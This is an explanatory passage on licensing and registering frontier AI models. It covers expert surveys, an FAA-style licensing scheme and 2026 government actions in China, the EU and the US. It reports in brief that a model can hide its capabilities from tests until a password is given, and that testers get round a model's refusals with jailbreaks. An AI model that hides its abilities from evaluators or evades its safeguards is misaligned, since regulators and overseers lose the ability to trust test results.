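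The "consensus" label has become fairly common. The University of Oxford said the paper was the first time that such a large and international group of experts had agreed on priorities for policymakers. Later in 2024, Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* described a statement issued in Venice by an overlapping group as the "first-ever consensus among leading scientists from both East and West" on regulating AI as a global public good.

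Agreement across the whole field would be much harder to reach. In an account of a meeting it held with Oxford's AI Governance Institute, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) pointed out that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled in geopolitical rivalry.

The agreement still carries some weight. The authors come from China, the United States, Europe and elsewhere, and include the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the late Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics. Hadfield and Qiqi Gao, of the East China University of Political Science and Law, brought knowledge of law and government. Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, told TIME that he had not signed the year's previous open letters and preferred this paper's cautiously optimistic tone. But researchers who think that talk of extreme risk is misguided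 were unlikely to co-write it.

Disclosures in the final version of the paper by Bengio and colleagues show that some co-authors had industry ties. Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Abbeel had co-founded the robotics company Covariant and was a partner at a venture capital firm. Hadfield had advised OpenAI until 2023. One co-author's comment on a forum copy of the preprint, which praised it for having "no participation from industry", was therefore too strong.

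In an email to TIME, Russell described the paper more fairly as "reasonably free of influence from vested interests". These ties are relevant, but they don't obviously explain the recommendations, because a technology executive or investor would usually lose more than they gained if people could sue over preventable harm and governments could halt a product.

Later publications have cited Bengio and colleagues' paper 232 times, according to the Scopus database. Citations measure attention rather than agreement, since people also cite work they disagree with.

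### What other experts think

When the preprint appeared, TIME reported that its recommendations were not new and closely matched the most popular policies in a May 2023 survey of experts. However, the survey doesn't show that registration, licensing and liability have much wider support than the paper's list of authors suggests.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports the survey. The researchers invited 92 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The respondents rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

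One statement in the survey was that companies should register large training runs with an appropriate government body beforehand. Of the 51 respondents, 40 agreed (78.4%) and five disagreed (9.8%). Most of the other statements had even stronger support, so registration ranked 43rd out of 50 by average score. Risk assessments before release, outside audits of models and tests for dangerous capabilities each had 98% agreement.

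People who worked at AI companies supported registration less than academics did, with an average score of 0.87 against 1.64, even though they were the most supportive group across the survey as a whole. They also gave a lower score to notifying the government before releasing a powerful model, 0.55 against 1.45. The groups were small and neither difference was statistically significant, so these scores are weak evidence that company staff liked safety practices more than they liked telling officials about them. Schuett and colleagues suspected that some respondents were unsure which government body would be appropriate.

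The idea behind capability triggers had more support, with 92.2% of respondents agreeing that a company should pause development if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities. None of the 50 statements was about licensing or liability. Even the statement on registration was about what companies should do, and a respondent could agree with it while opposing a law that requires it.

In August 2024, Uuk and colleagues asked experts whether 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. They told the experts to assume that each measure was legally required and well enforced by a competent regulator. They contacted 303 experts and received 76 complete replies, mostly from universities and non-profit organisations, with only 7.9% from industry.

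Thresholds at which a company must stop development or deployment received between 51% and 78% agreement, depending on the risk, but several respondents doubted that companies facing competition would actually stop. Sharing safety cases with a regulator scored relatively low, and 7% of respondents thought it wasn't yet technically feasible, one of the highest figures for any measure. Many thought registering training runs could help governments anticipate developments, but some pointed out that it would do little without powers to intervene. One worried that a "licence to compute" could be abused.

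Licensing and liability again weren't on the list. They came up only when Uuk and colleagues invited further suggestions. Respondents proposed licensing models, making vendors pay for damage, and criminal liability for harm caused by unaudited AI applications. Each suggestion shows only that at least one respondent liked the idea. The researchers warned that agreeing a measure would be effective isn't the same as endorsing it, since a respondent might think it would work but cost too much.

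The two surveys are therefore decent evidence that experts on AI safety and governance accept registration, but they do not measure how many support licensing or liability. Both samples also leaned towards people who already worked on AI risks.

### Costs and competition

Insurance Journal reported that some companies objected to the calls for regulation, saying they would face high compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks. Russell called the claim that regulation stifles innovation "ridiculous" and repeated his comparison with sandwich shops, which he said face more regulations than AI companies do. The comparison shows that a business can operate under rules, but it doesn't address the complaint about liability, because a sandwich shop can't cause the kind of loss that the authors feared from AI.

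TIME reported a more serious objection from some AI developers and commentators, who had warned that licensing would favour large companies because they can best afford the paperwork. Bengio called this a "completely false argument", since only companies building the largest and most capable models would need a licence. He thought the real danger was that companies would use their influence to weaken the law. Russell described the idea that big companies were cynically seeking regulation to shut out smaller ones as "utter nonsense on stilts".

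Bengio's reply holds for the great majority of small companies, which build on other people's models or train modest ones of their own, but not for a new company that wants to compete at the frontier. That company would need a licence for its first exceptionally capable model, and would have to make its safety case without the staff, test results and record of earlier approvals that an established rival could rely on.

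## How would a licence for frontier AI work?

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a licence in enough detail for a company to apply for one, which none of the scientists' statements do. It adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) process for approving new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a very large model and again before releasing it. The regulator is a hypothetical agency, the Federal AI Administration, inside the Department of Energy.

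### What would trigger the duty?

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress in 2023 for an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. That threshold has the same weakness as the Ditchley Park one, so a duty to apply before training needs some other trigger.

*Certified Safe* would require any developer that plans to use more than 10²⁶ operations to enter the licensing process. The model's predicted and measured capabilities would then determine how strict the safeguards must be. The regulator could also bring in a model that falls slightly short of the compute threshold, or one whose unusual design might make it more capable than expected for its compute.

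A law could license the company instead. A bill that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed in 2023 would have required "dominant" platforms to get a licence, with dominance judged by number of users and annual sales. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, point out that OpenAI was relatively obscure until it released ChatGPT, so a test of market size can miss an important AI developer.

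### Permission to train or permission to release?

Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one. A deployment licence works like drug approval. A company may build and test a model freely, but has to show that the model meets safety standards before releasing it widely. Most licences in high-risk industries are closer to this type.

A deployment licence alone would leave large gaps. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Developers also use new models internally and test them on small groups, so a model can have effects before anyone calls it "deployed". A company might never release a model, but use it to invent things and sell the inventions.

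A development licence would cover these cases. It could require a company to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. Similarly, American law requires experimental aircraft to have a special certificate for test flights and restricts how they operate.

The drawback of a development licence is that a regulator has to judge the application largely on predictions. Anderljung and colleagues also worry that badly designed rules could burden research on AI safety. *Certified Safe* proposes licences for both development and release, but allows for a first version that covers only release. That would be easier to set up, but would not yet address the risk of theft during training.

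### One model's route through the scheme

Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model called Heron with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Under *Certified Safe*, the company would first talk informally to the regulator about which of Heron's features it could later show to be safe. It would then report its planned compute. Because that exceeds the threshold, the regulator would appoint a board of senior inspectors and independent machine-learning experts to oversee the project.

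Next, the company would apply for permission to train. It would describe Heron's design, training data, intended users, training schedule and safety measures, and name data centres with good enough security. It would also have to predict Heron's performance at several points during training, with a margin of error for each prediction. The Ditchley Park signatories had asked for predictions too, but in this scheme they would have consequences. If the company overestimated Heron's performance, it would pay for safeguards that Heron didn't need, and if it underestimated it, the board could pause the training when Heron did better than expected.

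During the several months of training, the company would save copies of the unfinished model, known as checkpoints, and test them. If Heron turned out halfway through to know far more virology than predicted, the company would have to revise its predictions for later checkpoints and tighten its security if the new predictions were much higher. The board could halt the run if a model matched the best in the world only a third of the way through training and looked likely to improve much further.

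Meanwhile, the regulator would write a list of requirements for Heron, called a certification basis, and the company would plan experiments to show that Heron met each one. The FAA's lists are specific. One item requires an aircraft's emergency lights to stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs get extra items, and the Airbus A380, the world's largest passenger aircraft, had 32. If Heron learned to browse the web by itself, the regulator might require it to obey the files on websites that list which pages automated visitors should avoid.

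After training, the company would run its experiments, using techniques that bring out the model's worst behaviour. The regulator would have full access to Heron, including its inner workings, and would repeat a sample of the experiments, ideally without telling the company which ones. The regulator could also add its own private tests.

Heron might fail the virology requirement because skilled testers can still get round its refusals. The company could then offer more evidence, alter the model and repeat a large share of the tests, or ask to release Heron in a narrower setting. If it asked for a narrower release, the regulator could approve Heron only for vetted research laboratories. The approval document would list the permitted uses, and any other use would be illegal.

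The approval wouldn't need regular renewal, but the company would have to keep testing Heron, report harmful incidents and admit inspectors. Testing would continue because people find new ways to make an existing model do more. If inspectors found that the company had dropped a required safeguard, the regulator could fine it, or suspend or revoke the approval.

A company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would probably challenge that decision in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which examines how American courts might treat model licensing, finds that the right to fair procedure would require the government to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. Free-speech law might protect some algorithms or outputs, but wouldn't rule out regulation. Separate permissions for training and release could help meet the fair-procedure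 requirement, because the law could specify that permission to train creates no right to release.

### Nobody has agreed what counts as safe

Guha and colleagues argue that tests before sale work best when they resemble the way people will use a product. Car crash tests, for example, imitate common accidents. A model like Heron has no single use, so a regulator doesn't know which situations to test. Developers also update their models frequently, and an update can change a model's behaviour, so the regulator would have to decide which updates were large enough to need a new licence.

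*Certified Safe* accepts much of this. It grades the challenges to its own scheme as "shallow", "deep" or "blurry", where "blurry" means it isn't yet clear from the evidence how serious the challenge is. Writing a complete list of safety requirements is a deep challenge, and so is showing that a model meets them. The FAA can require that the expected number of casualties from a commercial space launch not exceed 0.0001, but nobody can reliably calculate such a figure for most risks from AI.

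A product can also pass all its tests and still be deadly. In 1937, an American company tested a new liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, for flavour, appearance and smell but not for toxicity, and it killed more than 100 people.

A dishonest company can also design its product to cheat tests. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. An AI developer might be able to do something similar, because researchers have shown that a model can imitate a less capable one until somebody enters a password.

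*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers the best reply, which is to start with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, and have regulators and outside experts closely monitor how companies apply them. Governments would urgently build expertise and replace some of the principles with specific rules as they learned more. This approach assumes that officials can judge whether a company's precautions are adequate before they know enough to write detailed rules. That is plausible, since finding a flaw in a safety argument is usually easier than writing the argument.

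But broad principles give officials a lot of discretion. A company that failed a "safe and secure" test could fairly complain that it had no way of knowing what would pass. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that principles give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce, and they assume that frontier developers can handle the uncertainty. That assumption is reasonable for a few rich companies, but much less so for a start-up.

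Guha and colleagues suggest running trials before introducing a full licensing system. In a "regulatory sandbox", companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision, and both sides learn what to test. Such trials in financial technology improved communication between companies and regulators.

Medical regulators are already working on how to handle updates to approved AI. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, and it has begun to explore plans under which one approval also covers limited later changes. These devices do narrow jobs, so the same approach may not suit a general-purpose model.

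### Who would staff the regulator?

A licensing agency would need people who can run the tests. The FAA service that certifies aircraft employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. AI specialists are harder to recruit, and *Certified Safe* cites research from 2020 in which only about 5% of people with AI doctorates worked in government.

The same report considers this problem unclear. A high threshold would mean few applications at a time, and the regulator could hire academics as consultants for particular projects. It could also charge the companies fees. Industry fees supply slightly more than half of the $4.6 billion that the FDA budgeted for the safety of medical products in 2024. But a regulator that depends on fees from a handful of AI companies may find it harder to refuse their applications.

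Recruitment would also take time. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a short version of the article by Guha and colleagues, says that creating an agency and its criteria would take months, if not years. This supports the consensus paper's advice to prepare for licensing before it becomes necessary. The US government isn't preparing for it. According to the Hoover Institution, a June 2026 executive order on sharing models with federal evaluators bars anyone from reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

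### Would licences protect the biggest companies?

In June 2023, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models, and that this would make several risks worse. If thousands of apps depend on one model, a single security flaw affects them all. If many employers screen applicants with the same tool, it may reject the same person everywhere. A few developers would also have great power over what people could say to chatbots and what opinions they heard back.

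Kapoor and Narayanan saw the industry's lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which companies turn regulation to their own advantage. They expected that if the lobbying succeeded, AI companies would dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders. The following month, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, gave a similar warning about concentrated power in his essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*.

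They had some reason for suspicion. Altman had asked for licences in public, and several of Anderljung's co-authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. But their paper warns that regulation can increase the power of established companies, and it suggests subsidies to help smaller developers comply. To guard against capture, it suggests relying on independent experts, rotating officials between jobs, and making officials wait before working for companies they used to regulate.

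Evidence on licensing from other industries is mixed. Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new drug to market, but that figure covers research and development, so it doesn't show how much the approval process adds. They also cite a 2015 White House report that found fewer people working in occupations that require a licence. But studies of previously unregulated health occupations found that licensing improved the quality of service.

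*Certified Safe* treats the burden on new companies as a shallow challenge, because training a frontier model is already too expensive for most small firms and the regulator could subsidise the rest. This seems too optimistic. The report says that companies with more products are likely to get faster approval and need less evidence, and its scheme lets the board consider an applicant's experience when deciding how closely to supervise it. A newcomer could therefore face a slower process than its rivals even if a subsidy covered the full cost.

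This objection is in some tension with the claim that governments can't enforce licensing, because a rule that everybody ignores won't concentrate power. Both can be true if small, law-abiding companies give up while criminals and foreign developers carry on, which would be the worst outcome.

### What if anyone can download the model?

A regulator can withdraw a model only while somebody controls it. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone with suitable computers run it. If Heron's developer did this, every downloaded copy would still work after the regulator revoked the licence. The regulator therefore can't undo a decision to license the release of an open model.

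A model's weights can also leak. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its language model LLaMA. Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted them on several websites within a week. Even when a developer keeps its weights secret, others commonly match or improve on a new result within one or two years.

Anderljung and colleagues regard open models as an important public good, but would hold back potentially dangerous ones until there is a safe way to release them. They compare this to the way security researchers keep quiet about a flaw while the company fixes it. *Certified Safe* adds that tests should reflect what users will be able to do, which for an open model includes retraining it to remove its refusals. Few highly capable models would be likely to pass such a test, so this licence could amount to a ban on open release at the frontier.

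A ban would have a downside. Guha and colleagues argue that licensing could make it harder for users to expose harms, and cite the argument in Howard's essay that openness has helped people find and fix security problems. Kapoor and Narayanan would also rather have many universities, companies and non-profits build and test the best models, although they accept that open models need guardrails.

The argument for openness is strong when the people who find a flaw can also fix it, as with ordinary software. It is weaker for a model that can help someone make a virus, because fixing the official version doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded.

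### Would the threshold last?

Kapoor and Narayanan think that falling costs would make licensing unworkable anyway. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition system to the same standard fell by a factor of 44. In 2023, they estimated that somebody could train Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, for less than $1 million, using 384 chips for 60 days. They think a compute threshold would work for a few years at most, after which too many people could afford a dangerous model for any government to police them.

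Falcon's developers trained it on A100 chips. At the speed Heim and Koessler give for that chip, the whole run took about 6 × 10²³ operations. That is roughly 1/160 of 10²⁶, so the scheme in *Certified Safe* would not have covered Falcon.

*Certified Safe* argues that secretly training a model above the threshold would be hard, because only a few data centres are big enough, cloud companies could check who their customers are, and inspectors could audit the sites. That assessment relied partly on reporting duties in President Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked. Guha and colleagues doubt that the United States could stop unlicensed training abroad.

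Secret use is a more serious problem. On the day Heron's training ended, its developer could copy the model and have its own engineers start using it. It could also get one version approved and release another. *Certified Safe* rates this challenge as deep and recommends protecting whistleblowers, since an employee first told regulators about Volkswagen's devices.

The threshold would also become outdated, for two reasons. According to *Certified Safe*, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years. The report cites a projection that matching the abilities of a model at the 10²⁶ threshold, which cost over $150 million in 2024, will cost only $1 million by 2028. It raises the concern that a fixed threshold would then cover anyone with a few chips.

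That conclusion doesn't follow from those figures. After four years at those rates, matching the 2024 model would take about one sixty-fourth of the compute, so the $1 million model would fall far below a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Reaching that threshold would still cost nearly $40 million.

The regulator could still be very busy, but with large companies. If 81 models pass 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, as forecast, each might need its own board. Raising the threshold would reduce this workload but exempt more models that are dangerous.

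*Certified Safe* suggests a simple duty to report at a lower threshold and full licensing at a higher one. It would let the regulator adjust the threshold over time. In 2026 Ansari supported using compute as a pre-screen, which fits this approach. But a model shouldn't go untested just because it falls below a threshold.

### Is drug approval the right comparison?

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard who wrote a history of the FDA, examined the idea of an "FDA for AI" with Carson Ezell in 2024. In a passage that *Certified Safe* quotes, they write that approval regulation operates in "the world of large samples and well-defined risks", and that AI fits badly into that world.

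The risks of a frontier model are harder to measure than those of a drug. A drug company can give the same compound to thousands of patients and count the side effects, and the FDA can compare a new drug with the record of earlier ones. A frontier model has countless uses and may change after release. A trial can measure a side effect that harms one patient in a thousand, but it can't estimate in the same way the chance of the catastrophes the scientists fear most, because they have never happened.

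Drug approval is also slow. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA's median review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications had fallen to 10.1 months, but researchers found that the agency may have saved time by relying on weaker evidence. When *Certified Safe* appeared, AI developers were releasing a new generation of models every year or two. Its scheme saves time by planning the tests while the model trains, but the paper still rates the possible damage to America's lead in AI as a deep challenge.

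Carpenter and Ezell also see an advantage in approval. A drug company has a strong reason to behave well with its current product because it will need the FDA's permission for the next one. AI developers would have the same reason, because frontier models go out of date quickly and they would soon need approval for a replacement.

Aircraft manufacturers need approval for new designs much less often. *Certified Safe* suggests that this may explain why Boeing was willing to mislead the FAA about its 737 MAX. Two of those aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. The example is uncomfortable because the FAA is the main model for the scheme. It shows that a detailed list of requirements gives little protection if the regulator depends on the company for the facts.

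### Registration and a narrower licence

According to Stanford HAI, many of the concerns about licensing also apply to registration. Concerns about identifying which models to cover carry over most clearly, because a register also needs a threshold.

A licensing system would be much easier to run if it covered only a handful of developers, but regulators would still need a way to test safety. The system would also do nothing about a dangerous model from a company outside the group. Brookings considers licensing especially inadequate if it covers only the largest efforts.

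| Objection to licensing | Does it also count against registration alone? | Does it weaken if the law covers only a handful of developers? |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed test of safety | Hardly, because the official checks facts rather than safety | Slightly, because officials can study each model more closely |
| Too few expert officials | Partly, because somebody has to check the filings | Yes, a great deal |
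| Large companies gain power | Hardly, because filing costs little | Yes for most small firms, but not for a newcomer at the frontier |
| Nobody can recall open models | Partly, because the register would lose track of copies | No, because one release is enough |
| Companies evade the rules | Yes | Yes for large training runs at home, but not for secret internal use or training abroad |
| The compute threshold ages | Yes | No, because a higher threshold misses more models |
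| Drug approval is a poor model | No, because registration involves no approval | Only on workload, because the risks remain just as hard to measure |

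## Do any governments already register or license advanced AI?

China won't let a company offer a chatbot to the public until officials have reviewed it, which is in effect licensing. The European Union makes developers report their largest models, but developers can release them without waiting for permission. The United States has no federal law requiring either review or reporting, but in June 2026 its government forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for nineteen days and got OpenAI to hold back one of its own.

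The scientists wanted governments to have the power to refuse approval, but they also asked for independent auditors and for developers to bear the burden of proof. Russell tried to list the behaviours that should keep a system off the market. The scientists said much less about appeals, though a company that loses the right to sell an expensive product will certainly want to appeal.

### China's filing system

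China requires providers of some generative AI services to carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The requirement applies to services offered to the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as a general-purpose chatbot could. It is part of the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023.

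China's filing requirement is in practice a deployment licence, though the Chinese word for filing, 备案, means putting something on record and sounds like registration. The regulator's provincial office examines the documents and tests the service, the national office reviews the case, and the company can't launch without a filing number.

A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks to check, in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccuracy in services where mistakes are especially harmful. The company samples its training data and drops any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. It then tests the model or hires someone else to. At least 90% of the model's answers to 1,000 sampled questions must be acceptable. It must also refuse at least 95% of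 the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 takes the same approach.

According to the regulator, 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, and more than 600 had by November 2025. Apps that only call someone else's filed model go through a lighter registration and must display that model's name and filing number.

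China's regulator has handled more services than the 165 models that forecasters expect to pass the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028, which is relevant to the worry that no agency could cope with licensing. But its job is easier than the one the scientists had in mind, because it mostly checks what chatbots will write about sensitive subjects. The 31 risks don't include a model escaping human control or helping somebody make a virus. A 90% pass mark would be useless for those dangers anyway, since a single good answer about making a virus could be enough.

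The Measures also don't apply to a model that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so a developer can train a very powerful model and use it internally without filing anything. Anderljung and colleagues described this gap in deployment licences.

### The EU's duty to notify

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing well ahead, so the duty can arise before training ends.

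This is registration because the developer can release the model without the Commission's approval. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but if the Commission disagrees, the only result is that the Act's stricter duties apply. The developer then has to reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

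The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and tell a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It has to find a reason before it can take a dangerous model off the market, and developers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

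The part of the system closest to a safety case is in a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which Meta refused to sign. Companies that sign it send the Commission a report on each covered model by the time they release the model, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. They also have to use outside evaluators in most cases.

### The American order of June 2026

The American events began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a framework through which developers could show the government their most capable models early.

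The order describes three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of how well the model can hack.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that the operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

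Every step is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part of it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order probably couldn't have authorised one anyway. According to an analysis in Just Security, mandatory licensing would need either an existing statute, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new law from Congress.

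The trigger depends on what a model can do, as the Ditchley Park signatories wanted, and not on the computation used to train it. But only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help design a biological virus would fall outside the framework unless it was also good at breaking into computers. Because the tests are classified, outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is sensible. Tech Policy Press argued that a threshold isn't enough, and that officials should also look for changes made after training and consider whether the developer will release the weights.

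The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said the framework could fail if major developers declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short to find the dangers. It also noted that the order provides no new money and leaves unclear what resources agencies would have for testing.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

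On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. On 12 June, the company received a government letter ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everybody.

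The government didn't publish the letter, but a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Most of what the public knows about the dispute therefore comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in presenting its model as safe.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier model releases.

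Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), reports that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 deprived attackers of very little.

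Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. Testers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic reports, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, published in *Fortune*.

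The legal basis was most likely the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends such letters to companies selling chips to China, but applying one to all foreigners everywhere was unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

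Ten days after an order disclaiming licensing, the government imposed what was formally a licence requirement, using an older law that Congress wrote for a different purpose. That law also exempts most export-control decisions from the statute companies normally use to challenge agencies in court.

The episode is a poor test of whether licensing works, because it lacked most of what the scientists proposed. No published standard set out how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify an order, and the order came after release. But the episode shows why a developer might prefer a proper licence. Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others, yet this did not protect it from the order three days after launch. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, Anthropic would have had a document approving the release, and the regulator would have needed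 grounds to revoke it.

Anthropic agreed that "the government should have the ability to block unsafe deployments", through a statutory process that is transparent and based on technical facts. It also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores each technique on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score close to zero on added ability. A scale like this could give a regulator part of the standard that Russell couldn't supply in 2023, though it would be better if the companies under review didn't write it.

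### OpenAI's limited release

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 June, OpenAI said that it was releasing the model first to a small group of partners at the government's request and had told officials who they were. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, citing The Information, reported that the administration would go further and approve customers case by case. The criteria for approval were unclear.

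OpenAI had tested the model and rated it below the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. The model found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI complained that this sort of process kept good tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems, and shouldn't become the long-term default.

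After more testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. A source told Axios that the government had given the company permission (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

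### A licence that officially doesn't exist

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, disputes the official's version in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so OpenAI could hardly treat the government's request as optional.

This is a reasonable inference about OpenAI's motives. The company knew that the government had just removed a rival's best models with a letter, and it said that cooperating was the "strongest path to broader availability". No law stopped it from releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but in practice the process worked like a deployment licence, because the company waited while officials tested the model and released it when they were satisfied. Two cases in one month don't establish a permanent system, though, and Conner's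 claim that the president has "assumed control" over new releases overstates what they show.

The Trump administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) announced that the campaign group Protect Democracy was suing for information about it. The following week, a coalition wrote to the president asking him to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic unknowns, such as which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

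The framework leaves out open models, Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A lobbyist told Axios that it was never going to be the right tool for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. That is true of any voluntary scheme for American companies, but it means the government doesn't ask to see open models before release, even though it can't recall them afterwards. The EU's duty to notify does cover open models above its threshold.

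Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a safety decision from a political one. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling the company out. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system without any rhyme or reason". Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects that outsiders cannot check. He points out that officials could, in principle, secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

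### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the administration announced another executive order and the White House Accord, an agreement signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. At the announcement, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

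The Accord contained four commitments but no dates. A government task force on AI, which adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, met the six companies on 3 December to set some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
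| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring in minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members check that it is keeping to the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

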